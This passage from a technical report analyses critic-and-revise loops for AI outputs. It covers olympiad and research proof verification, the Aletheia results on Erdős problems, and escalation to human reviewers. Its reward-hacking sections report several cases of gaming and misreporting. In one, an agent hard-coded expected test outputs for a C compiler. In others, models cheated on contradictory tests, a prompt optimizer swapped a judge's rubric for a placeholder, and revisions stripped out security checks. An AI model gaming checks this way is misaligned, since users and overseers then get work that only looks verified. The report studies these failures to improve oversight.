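Seven independent repetitions of the first check would have cut f below 0.001 and t to about 0.55. The comparison is rough, since a check of one half of a proof can't find an error in the other, but it suggests that mostly the same wrong proofs pass each time. Even so, when Huang, Tang and colleagues repeated the check on the whole proof, rejecting it if any call found a flaw gave better results as the number of calls grew, while a majority vote hardly changed the results.

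Some of the apparent false rejections were justified. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a proof that the human graders had marked correct. In nine, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders had missed, and only two rejections were nonsense. Of 20 such rejections by the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense. A strict rule therefore does much less harm with a strong critic than with a weak one, which may raise an unfounded objection on any call.

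Another approach is to give each call something different to read. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite a proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then checks the modules one at a time. In one olympiad proof, a lemma established that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later step used the lemma as if it showed that all nonzero elements of the set had the same sign, which is a stronger claim. The critic caught this when it checked the later step against the lemma's exact statement. At every level of precision, the method found more errors than a critic reading the whole proof. Barkallah and colleagues also repeat the whole process and reject a proof if any run finds an error. Each added run catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

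### Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline

The best-known loop of this kind attempted the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, use one model as both generator and critic, in six steps:

1. The generator writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour above finding the answer, and asks for partial results if the model can't complete the proof.
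2. The generator reviews and improves its own work. This gives it a second allowance of reasoning, because Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its limit of 32,768 tokens in the first step.
3. The critic goes through the solution and writes a bug report, which divides problems into critical errors and justification gaps. A critical error breaks the argument, so the critic skips whatever depends on it but still checks the independent parts. A gap is a step that may be true but lacks a full argument, so the critic assumes the step and carries on. The critic may not repair anything.
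4. In an optional step, the model reviews the bug report and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The generator revises the solution using the report, and the new version goes back to step 3. If the generator disagrees with a complaint, the prompt encourages it to make the passage clearer.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the critic five times, and gives up if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing.

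Step 4 partly offsets the false rejections that the five passes cause. Without it, the generator might spend many rounds repairing sound arguments. Huang and Yang write that the critic seldom misses a critical error and that running it again would very likely catch one it had missed, but they did not measure its error rates. They also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's replies vary little, so the five passes provide less independent evidence than they could. Huang, Tang and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 to get varied checks.

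The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. For comparison, Huang and Yang cite tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on mathematics contests. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the most promising one, which people then graded. GPT-5 scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%.

Huang and Yang give their own accuracy as about 85.7%, but five perfect solutions out of six would be 83.3%, whether counted by problems or by points (35 of 42). A score of 36 points would give 85.7%, so the figure may include one point for partial work on the sixth problem, but they do not explain it. The baselines seem to be shares of points, since 21.4% is 9 of 42 and 38.1% is 16 of 42.

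The comparison also doesn't control for computation. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" until it produced a solution, without reporting how many. In their first experiments, they suggested that Gemini use induction for one problem and analytic geometry for another. It later solved both without hints, but used more computation, and they don't say how much. The procedure solved five problems, far more than the best baseline, but some of that gap may come from extra computation that would have helped even without a critic.

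MathArena later ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. This is better evidence that the pipeline works, because the contest took place after the code was public and someone else ran the test. However, it again compares a long loop with a model working alone.

### The rerun on new problems

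Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the same code on a harder set of problems in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. They built a benchmark of 60 proof problems, half basic and half advanced, and had experts grade every solution from 0 to 7. They also report the settings that Huang and Yang's paper leaves open. Each run had at most 30 iterations of checking and repair, and it stopped early with a solution after five passes in a row or without one after ten failures in a row. They made up to 100 runs in parallel on each problem until at least one returned a solution.

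| | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Basic problems (30) | 55.2% | 69.5% |
| Advanced problems (30) | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| of which newly written (18) | 15.9% | 17.5% |
| of which altered from the 2024 olympiad (6) | 7.1% | 19.1% |
| of which from the 2025 US olympiad (6) | 33.3% | 52.4% |

The pipeline helped much less than in the original experiment, and it hardly helped on the newly written problems. A single problem could take thousands of model calls, because the pipeline allowed up to 100 runs of up to 30 iterations each.

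Many flawed proofs still received five passes in a row. The pipeline returned solutions for 28 of the 30 advanced problems but scored only 24.8%, or 52 of 210 points, so at most seven of those solutions can have earned full marks. Even if a score of six, for a nearly correct proof, counts as a success, at most eight succeeded and at least 20 were seriously incomplete or wrong.

One reason may be a blind spot of the kind in the table above, where precision after five passes was 24%. Another is the number of runs. If each run on a problem has a 2% chance of ending with a wrong proof that passes five times, and the model never finds a correct one, 100 runs have an 87% chance of producing an accepted wrong proof. Requiring five passes limits errors per draft, but the chance of accepting a wrong proof for a problem still grows with each run if the pipeline keeps trying until something passes.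 A lower limit on runs would probably have left more problems unanswered and made the answers more reliable.

These results are for models from 2025. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, have since announced perfect scores for their AI systems on the 2026 olympiad problems.

### Three levels of retry

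Huang and Yang's loop either revises a failed proof or starts a new run. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a system for research problems that also separates the proof from its plan. They had found that models give up a plan too easily. When a step turns out to be hard, the model switches strategy, and after several rounds it has tried many approaches without completing any.

In QED's mode for hard problems, one agent writes a plan, which breaks the theorem into precise intermediate claims and records which claims depend on which. A second agent writes the proof. If the critic rejects the proof, another agent reads the critic's reports and decides what went wrong:

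| Diagnosis | Response | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is sound, but the proof has errors | Write the proof again under the same plan | 3 proofs per version of the plan |
| The plan has gaps | Change the plan, then write a new proof | 2 revisions per plan |
| The approach is wrong | Make a new plan from scratch | 3 plans |

These limits allow up to 18 proofs if the two revisions include the first version of the plan, and 27 if they don't. A single cap of 18 would instead let the system use all 18 attempts on a hopeless plan, or abandon a good plan after one faulty proof.

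The critic in QED is strict because it makes many checks. It first compares the theorem in the proof with the original problem word by word, in case the generator has altered the problem, and then checks the citations and the overall structure. It reads the proof step by step only if the proof passes these checks. The critic also receives only the finished proof, not the generator's reasoning.

An and colleagues tested the system on 18 research projects from seven experts or groups of experts, and it solved five, at a cost of about $50 to $1,000 each. One solution was a sharp estimate of how likely a certain random walk on an infinite tree is to return to its starting point. The expert compared the result to work in established specialist journals.

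The solved projects needed fewer rounds than the limits allow. In ten of their 13 planning-mode runs, the system never made a second plan from scratch. Ten runs had three or fewer listed proof versions, and none had more than six. These figures cover only successful projects, but they resemble the results for code, where most repairs also came early.

The evidence for separating plans from proofs comes from two probability problems. GPT-5.5 Pro made five separate attempts at each and never produced a complete proof. QED's simpler mode, which revises proofs without a fixed plan, also failed on both, and its manuscripts were at most ten pages long. The planning mode produced accepted proofs of 20 and 15 pages. But An and colleagues chose these problems partly because the full system had solved them, and they did not give the systems equal computation.

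### What 17 correct acceptances can show

With GPT-5.5 as the critic, QED checked 214 candidate proofs across all 18 projects and accepted 17, all of which experts confirmed. An and colleagues call this a false-positive rate of zero, but they divide by the number of accepted proofs, so in this report's terms it is a precision of 100%.

Seventeen proofs is a small sample. If a share x of accepted proofs were wrong, the chance of seeing 17 correct ones in a row would be (1 − x)¹⁷. That chance is 50% when x is 4%, 17% when x is 10% and 5% when x is 16%, so the 95% lower confidence bound on precision is about 84%.

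That calculation treats the 17 proofs as independent, and they probably aren't. Four of the five solved projects used GPT models, and one of those four contained many smaller problems. If the 17 proofs came from those four projects, and the proofs within each project were either all correct or all wrong, the effective sample size would be four and x could be as high as 53%. The right upper limit for x is probably between that figure and the one that assumes independence.

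The critic rejected 197 candidates and accepted no wrong ones. If at least half of the rejected candidates were wrong, f is below about 3% by the same 95% standard, again assuming independence. That would make this critic much stricter than those in the worked examples. The true-accept rate t is unknown because experts did not grade the rejected proofs, some of which may have been correct.

### Aletheia and the 700 Erdős problems

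A much larger test, of Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia, gave a very different result. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, which is based on the Gemini Deep Think model, as generating, verifying and revising solutions in natural language. If the critic judges a solution correct, Aletheia outputs it. A solution that needs minor fixes goes to a reviser, and one with a critical flaw goes back to the generator for a fresh start. Aletheia can also admit failure, which this report calls abstention.

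This works well on olympiad problems. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) reports that Aletheia scored just above 90% on the advanced problems of the DeepMind benchmark, with experts grading the proofs. The January 2026 version of Deep Think came close to that score without Aletheia but used more computation, so on this test the agent reduced computation more than it improved accuracy.

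In December 2025, a team led by DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom's online database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 212 solutions came back as potentially correct. Mathematicians graded these and reached a definite verdict on 200. The other 12 were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended.

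| Human verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Experts rejected 187 of the 200 machine-approved solutions, 137 for flawed mathematics and 50 for answering the wrong question. In most of the 50, Aletheia used a different but legitimate meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the conventions on Bloom's site. In others, the database or Erdős's own paper contained a mistake that made the problem too easy.

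Only four of the remaining 13 solutions contained apparently new results, and two of those answered part of a problem. In four more cases Aletheia had come up with a solution that already existed elsewhere, and in five it had located a published solution. The number of new results had once been nine, but it fell as the team and outside experts found earlier solutions. Feng and colleagues say the longest and hardest part of the work was this search, along with checking whether each solution addressed the intended problem.

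A critic doesn't have to be unusually bad to pass 137 flawed solutions. If it accepted 90% of valid solutions, the 63 it passed imply about 70 valid ones among the 700. The other 630 were wrong, and it passed 137 of them, so f would be about 0.22. This is close to the rate in the worked examples, though here it applies to whole problems after all revisions. With only one problem in ten solved, that rate is high enough to make most acceptances wrong.

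QED's critic was more selective, accepting 8% of individual candidates, while Aletheia returned a solution to 30% of the problems. QED also used a newer model, and the experts who judged its proofs had supplied the problems themselves, which left less room for misreading. DeepMind's team used the critic to reduce 700 problems to a number that a small group could read, and for that purpose it can be better to pass a wrong proof than to reject a correct one. The team's paper gives no grades for the other 488 problems, so it is unknown whether the critic rejected any correct proofs.

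Human grading has limits too. Most of the initial graders were not specialists in the relevant field and worked quickly. Five mathematicians graded the original solution to problem 1051, the most interesting of the new results. Four accepted it, and the fifth objected that one step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without enough detail. They still disagreed after discussing it, so Feng and colleagues published a solution from another run. Assessors may also have disagreed about Aletheia's later attempts at First Proof, a set of research-level problems, because *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts six solutions as accepted by a majority of them.

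A stricter critic could have removed many of the 137 flawed proofs, but requiring more passes would have done little about the 50 proofs that answered the wrong question. If the critic misreads the problem in the same way as the generator, a valid proof of the wrong statement passes every time. Formal proof has the same limitation. OpenAI's August 2026 results on ten open problems all came with certificates from Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a check confirms the proof of the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

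A correct proof may not solve the intended problem, even when the problem was copied exactly from its source. Aletheia found a correct, nontrivial solution to Erdős problem 75 as the database listed it, and the database had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős himself had written the problem down wrongly.

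## Outputs that satisfy the critic without being better

A wrong draft can pass because the critic misses an error. Written feedback adds another way, because the comments show the generator what the critic checks.

Suppose the critic in the contract pipeline objects that a summary doesn't cover termination. The generator can reread clause 14 and report the notice period, or it can add the sentence "The contract also contains provisions on termination." Either change may remove the objection, and the second takes less work. But a summary that passes the second way is no more useful to the purchasing department than the one the critic rejected. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score that stands in for a goal without getting closer to the goal.

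When the critic accepts a wrong draft by chance, its earlier comments play no part, so the false-accept rate f is the same for second drafts as for first drafts. In reward hacking, f rises because the comments steer the generator towards wrong drafts that pass. In the worked example for the success formula (p = 0.4, t = 0.9, f = 0.2), the critic accepts 48% of first drafts, and 75% of those accepted are correct. If only 30% of revisions are correct and f rises to 0.6, the critic accepts 69% of second drafts, but only 39% of those accepted are correct. Over both attempts, the loop delivers 50% of items correctly and 34% wrongly. With two independent drafts, it would deliver 55% correctly and 18% wrongly.

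But f can also rise without any trick. If the generator repairs every fault the critic mentions, the remaining faults are the ones the critic can't detect. For this reason, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does not treat a program that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones as proof of reward hacking. It requires further evidence, such as values copied from the visible tests or a fixed answer that happens to pass them. Hidden tests can also miss reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that agents often combine a general algorithm with shortcuts, so their programs pass many of the hidden tests too. Language models that judged the solutions detected reward hacking more effectively than the hidden tests did.

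### Essay scores in self-refinement

In an early demonstration, Pan, He and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds, with the same model as author and judge (*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, 2024). The judge commented on each version and scored it from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style. Three people also rated each version using the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions from the same series.

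With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose far above the human scores and stayed high while the human scores fell in the last round. Only the grammar and punctuation scores kept rising from both the judge and the human raters. GPT-4 also scored its own essays too high, but the human ratings of its later versions improved.

A second copy of the GPT-3.5 judge, which saw one essay at a time without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the revised essays did not get inflated scores from GPT-3.5 in general. Most of the inflation seems to have come from judging inside a conversation that the author could also see. The inflation was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when one saw more than the other. A pipeline could guard against it by giving the final draft to a fresh copy of the judge, which takes little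 extra compute.

### PROCTOR and the rewriting of prompts

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports reward hacking in production systems for contract analysis, compliance review and code-quality assessment. The main system, PROCTOR, is an outer loop that rewrites the shared prompt that an agent uses for every item, rather than repairing single outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can therefore affect a whole class of later answers.

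In the compliance work, a language model that favoured certain standard terms compared the agent's reason for flagging a clause with a human reviewer's reason. The optimizer, the model that rewrites the prompt, added an instruction to wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the two rates probably cover different cases: none of the ten test sets has a number of cases that could produce both percentages.

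The optimizer also made the prompt worse when the reference answers were wrong. A data-processing fault had labelled an agreement without mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission and lost marks for it, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In some early runs, agents scored perfectly because they had access to the expected answers.

A separate loop tuned a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the program reading its replies silently filled in a 3 for every quality. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores than the original judge's frequent 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The selection step promoted the placeholder prompt, and only a human audit caught the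 mistake.

Wahi also tried to improve the code judge by editing its rubric. With the original rubric, the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores for 25 of 54 code directories. Four rounds of edits, including stricter definitions and caps on the score for known defects, gave 23 to 25 matches. Asking for the rationale before the score, with the rubric unchanged, gave 28 matches and cut the average error from 0.72 to 0.57 points.

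It is clearer that the rubric edits failed than that the new order helped. The new order produced three more matches than the original in a single run, which could easily be chance. Engineers had scored only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to imitate them had scored the other 39. The final prompt matched 80% of the scores on the 15 directories that Wahi used for tuning. If those 15 are among the 54, it matched only about 41% of the rest.

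### Mechanical checks that outrank a model

PROCTOR's main safeguard is that no language model can overrule a mechanical check. One model diagnoses the failed cases, and the optimizer drafts a change to the prompt. Ordinary rules then reject the change if it:

- adds more than one example or, except in a major restructuring, makes more than two edits;
- tells the agent to read files, browse or run commands;
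- breaks the prompt's structure or alters the required output format.

A change that passes the mechanical checks goes to another model, the Teacher, which judges whether it states a general rule or merely memorises test cases. If the Teacher approves, PROCTOR applies the change to the prompt and reruns the training cases. It keeps the change only if the measured pass rate is at least as high as it was without the change.

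A failed mechanical check, a rejection by the Teacher and a drop in the pass rate each send the change back to the optimizer, which gets up to three attempts for each kind of failure. If those run out, PROCTOR restores the last working prompt. The order of the checks also saves money. The mechanical checks cost almost nothing. In one run of 100 cases, the models that diagnosed, drafted and graded the change used about 15,000 tokens, while the test runs used about 45 million.

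This arrangement works well only if mechanical rejections are nearly always right, because they cannot be appealed. In PROCTOR, the optimizer's instructions allowed three new examples and four edits, but the mechanical check allowed only one new example and two edits, so the optimizer could follow its instructions exactly and still be rejected.

Over about 50 iterations, Wahi's logs recorded 13 rejections and reversions:

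| Event | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| Change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Change added too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed a case that no honest answer could pass | 1 |

Wahi counts each of these as a bad promotion that PROCTOR prevented, which gives PROCTOR too much credit. The placeholder case is the incident described above, in which the bad prompt won and a person found it later. The two rejections for too many examples could be due to the mismatch between the optimizer's instructions and the check, so those changes may have been harmless.

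The six reverted changes are better evidence, because all of them had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher, and one cut a test set's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the cases therefore caught more harmful changes than any check that only read the text. Wahi doesn't report how many good changes the checks rejected or how many bad ones they missed.

PROCTOR also withholds some cases from the optimizer and checks only the overall pass rate on them. In the largest test set, one round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the one result that supports a claim of generalization, but 10.5 points amounts to only two of the 19 cases. Most other held-out sets have four to eight cases, and test sets with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out cases.

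Wahi admits several weaknesses. The Teacher is a language model, and it reads text that another model generated to pass its review. The optimizer keeps the Teacher's objections between attempts, so a change that passes on the third attempt may be better, or may only be more likely to pass. The scan for forbidden instructions catches only the phrasings on its list. All the models came from one family, most results come from single runs, and outsiders can't reproduce the study because the systems are internal.

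### Qualities that the critic does not check

Revision can also damage a quality that the critic doesn't check. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) began with ten C and Java programs that had passed security reviews. They had GPT-4o revise each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt. The average program had 2.1 security flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. The number of critical flaws rose by 37.6% after five rounds. In one series, the prompt asked only for general improvement, and by the second round GPT-4o had simplified a database function by removing its protection against malicious input.

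Prompts that asked for new features led to 158 flaws, and prompts that asked for better security still led to 38. Part of the difference may be due to the amount of new code, since flaws increased with the code's complexity.

The loop Shukla and colleagues tested had no critic, so GPT-4o had to keep changing programs that had nothing wrong with them. A loop that stops when a draft passes would make fewer unnecessary changes. They advise at most three rounds without human review, but their data don't show that three rounds are safe. Flaws appeared from the first rounds, and the differences between neighbouring rounds were not statistically significant.

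Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, added critics to a similar experiment with Python and Java programs. After each change, a security scanner, the program's tests or both could reject the new version. A separate language model, not involved in these decisions, compared the final program with the original and counted security problems, including ones the scanner's rules didn't cover. The table shows how often programs had more problems after ten rounds of changes by GPT-5-Nano than before.

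| Critic | More serious flaws according to the scanner | More security problems according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Scanner | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and scanner | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0% | 2.1% |

When the scanner was the critic, its results looked perfect, but the hidden problems remained. In one case, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted the function `validate_user_input`. The remaining code matched none of the scanner's patterns for known flaws, so the scanner accepted it.

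Chen and colleagues argue that the scanner made hidden damage more common, possibly because the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and made bolder changes. The evidence for this is weak. The percentages are consistent with 96 runs per method, in which case the rise from 12.5% to 20.8% would be from 12 runs to 20, which could be chance. With both the tests and the scanner, the rate was the same as with no critic.

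The full system first lists the functions and code patterns that protect the program, then rejects changes that remove the important ones. This check, also mechanical, reduced hidden damage to 2.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the system because the reviewing model counted missing safeguards as problems. The system also completed only 77% of the requested changes, while the loop without a critic completed all of them.

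Tests can also miss faults in a program's ordinary functions. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests used the features together. Nearly all agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Every query feature worked alone, but the code for grouping results couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables.

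The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, and more rounds of work did not reliably close them. In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a C compiler stored the test programs' expected output in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the table version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

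Such deliberate exploits were rare. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but most of it came from features that didn't work together or from missed edge cases. Adding tests that combined features cut the database gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points. A more complete critic helps when the generator can do the work but hasn't been told it is required, and helps less when the work is too hard.

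### Hidden and independent critics

One possible solution is to hide the critic from the generator. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested this in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests of coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions, so that a program could pass only by violating its description, which they counted as cheating. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on one set of altered tasks from 33% to 38%.

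Hiding the tests from models cut cheating almost to zero but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Read-only access restored that performance and stopped models from passing by editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

Hiding feedback stops the comments from steering the generator, but it doesn't correct the critic's errors. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, gave the generator no written feedback. The generator wrote programs in batches of eight, and the two best became the starting point for the next batch. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. On a task that required merging touching intervals, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests. A typical faulty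 program also merged the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks.

Gozel treats this as gaming by selection. But the gap appeared in the first batch, and at most six programs per run avoided it, so the generator and judge probably misread the task in the same way from the start. When Opus 4.8 tried the task itself, it succeeded once in three attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded all three times. With Haiku as judge, only 4 of 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests.

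A judge can be more independent if it solves the problem before seeing the draft, then accepts only a matching answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that this reduced the false-accept rate to 0.012. According to Gozel, the rate in Zhou's tests was 0.719 when the judge reasoned step by step with the draft in view.

Gozel tried the same method on the interval task, and none of the 96 programs in either run scored well while failing the hidden tests. On a task that involved reading time durations, the number of such programs rose from 37 and 41 in two runs to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong. The experiment is small, since the problem could occur in only two of Gozel's four tasks. But the method clearly needs a judge that can solve the task, and a team can easily check this beforehand by giving the judge a few items with known answers.

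Adding judges from other companies does not guarantee independence either, because their errors overlap, as Kohli found. Zhou trained a generator to satisfy three judges at once, and the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%. A fourth judge, not used in the training, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%, while the generator's accuracy stayed the same. A few rounds of revision put far less pressure on a critic than training does, so these numbers don't carry over directly. But they show that a generator can learn to make errors that are also accepted by a judge it wasn't trained against.

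Wahi explains that new test cases and new judges protect against different problems. New cases can expose a prompt tailored to the old ones, while a new judge may catch wording that the old judge would still favour. Even a hidden test set that returns only a pass rate can lose its independence if a team keeps using that rate to choose between versions. A final check needs cases that played no part in those choices.

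Zhong and colleagues also let the generator stop and flag a faulty task for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Without that option, a generator facing contradictory tests can only fail or cheat, and it has to try again after each rejection.

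## Escalation to human review

Letting a model flag a faulty task for a person is a simple form of escalation, and it reduced cheating in the experiment by Zhong and colleagues. An escalated item leaves the loop, and a person corrects the draft, writes a new one or decides that nothing should go out.

When a model abstains instead of escalating, nobody takes over the item. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that research on abstention often ignores what happens next, whereas research on "learning to defer" usually models the expert who receives the item. An escalation rate alone is hard to interpret because the outcome also depends on the reviewers. A loop that hands over 20% of its items may work very well if reviewers settle nearly all of them correctly, and badly if they guess. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, therefore judges the loop and its reviewers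 as one system.

People can also approve every output before delivery or check a sample afterward. The arrangements differ in whether a person can catch a wrong draft that the critic accepted.

| Arrangement | Items a person sees | Wrong drafts the critic accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | None | Go out |
| Escalation | Those the loop hands over | Go out, unless another trigger applies |
| Approval of every output | All | The reviewer may catch them |
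| Spot checks | A sample of delivered outputs | The reviewer may catch those in the sample |

Human approval is the strongest control and the slowest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it turns into rubber-stamping at high volume, and recommends individual approval only for high-value decisions and cases involving vulnerable people.

### What sends an item to a person

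The simplest trigger for escalation is reaching the retry cap. This escalates hard items, impossible ones, and any for which the critic rejects every draft. In the mixed-difficulty example from the discussion of caps, 97% of the items left after four attempts are hard.

A critic can also send an item to human review because it is unsure. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, final formulas usually had a higher error rate after an "unsure" verdict than after a "no", so unsure items go to the front of the review queue. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a system for labelling e-commerce data, sends 21.7% of items to people. Its two models were right on only 40% and 34% of these, compared with at least 75% on the other items. For about half of the items sent to people, neither model could find the right answer, and the rest needed only a better choice of model.

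High stakes are a reason to involve a person even when the draft is probably right. A purchasing department might want a lawyer to read every summary of a contract worth over a million euros. This can catch bad summaries that the critic accepted, but the lawyer will mostly see correct ones and may start to skim.

A pipeline should escalate immediately when information is missing. If a contract refers to an annex that is not in the file, no rewrite can supply the price listed there, but a person may be able to find it with a phone call.

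How a trigger is set can matter as much as which trigger is used. Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe three stages that label a text as safe, unsafe or "escalate". Each stage samples the model's answer repeatedly until one label is clearly ahead. If the stage reaches its sample limit first, the text moves to the next stage, or to a clinician after the third. With a limit of 50 samples per stage, no label could get far enough ahead, so every text went to a clinician, and the system used more tokens than at any other setting. With a limit of 100, clinicians received 6 of 161 texts in one dataset and 2 of 250 in another.

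The extra sampling did not reduce missed cases. At every workable setting, the system labelled the same 5 of 50 posts from a suicide-related forum as safe. Karnam and Joshi attribute some of these misses to doubtful labels, since two of the writers explicitly denied suicidal intent. But a trigger based on uncertainty cannot catch an error that the model makes consistently. Karnam and Joshi also suggest recording whether the system escalated because the samples ran out or because the model chose "escalate", since clinicians currently can't tell which happened.

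### The handover report

Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture*, describe a more complete design, called MAKA, which recommends corrections to the machining of titanium rotor blades. Its critic applies four kinds of check:

- The recommendation answers the engineer's question.
- Every number comes from a recorded calculation.
- Every machining rule it cites is in the system's knowledge store.
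- The correction is physically plausible and within safe limits.

The critic must escalate when it reaches its review limit, but it can escalate sooner. A good overall score does not offset a failed check.

MAKA compares measurements from 16 blades at matching points. One reason to escalate is that the errors at some points vary irregularly from one blade to the next. A correction based on past blades may not suit the next blade at those points, so the critic can call for a cautious correction or an engineer's judgement.

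MAKA's handover report includes the draft, the failed checks and the information still needed. In the contract pipeline, such a report might include the third summary, the objection that the contract sets a 60-day notice period but an amendment sets 90, and the question of whether both parties signed the amendment. A lawyer can answer that question without rereading the contract. With a message saying only that the summary failed three times, the lawyer would have to find the conflict again.

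In MAKA, an engineer reviews escalated cases and must also approve every accepted recommendation before it reaches the machine. The engineer can overrule the critic, and the system records the decision.

In tests with six models, the researchers removed some of the hints about which calculation tools a task needed. With the critic, the system recovered all the missing tools in about 61% of the affected runs. This is good evidence that the critic's repairs work, but the tests did not measure whether the reports helped engineers make decisions.

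### When another attempt beats escalation

Suppose the mixed example, in which half the items are easy and half are hard, also has reviewers who correctly settle either 90% or 60% of the items they receive. The last two columns use the 90% reviewers and the stricter critic, with f = 0.02 instead of 0.2.

| Attempts before escalation | Sent to people | Correct overall, reviewers 90% right | Correct overall, reviewers 60% right | Sent to people, f = 0.02 | Correct overall, f = 0.02 |
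|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 83% | 67% | 63% | 93% |
| 2 | 31% | 77% | 68% | 46% | 93% |
| 3 | 21% | 73% | 67% | 38% | 93% |
| 4 | 15% | 70% | 66% | 33% | 93% |

With the original critic and the better reviewers, every extra attempt lowers accuracy. Out of 10,000 items, the second attempt saves people 2,055 reviews, but the critic passes 750 wrong drafts. Reviewers would have got only about 206 of the 2,055 wrong, so the retry adds about 544 errors.

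To see when this reverses, let s be the share of waiting items that the critic would accept on the next attempt, π the share of those accepted drafts that are correct, and h the reviewers' accuracy. Items that the critic rejects go to a reviewer either way, so only the accepted ones make a difference. Another attempt changes the share of waiting items that end up correct by

s(π − h).

Another attempt therefore raises accuracy only if π is greater than h, the reviewers' accuracy. In the example, π is 64% on the second attempt, 52% on the third and 43% on the fourth. A second attempt helps only if reviewers are right less than 64% of the time. With reviewers who are right 60% of the time, two attempts are best, because a third would lower accuracy.

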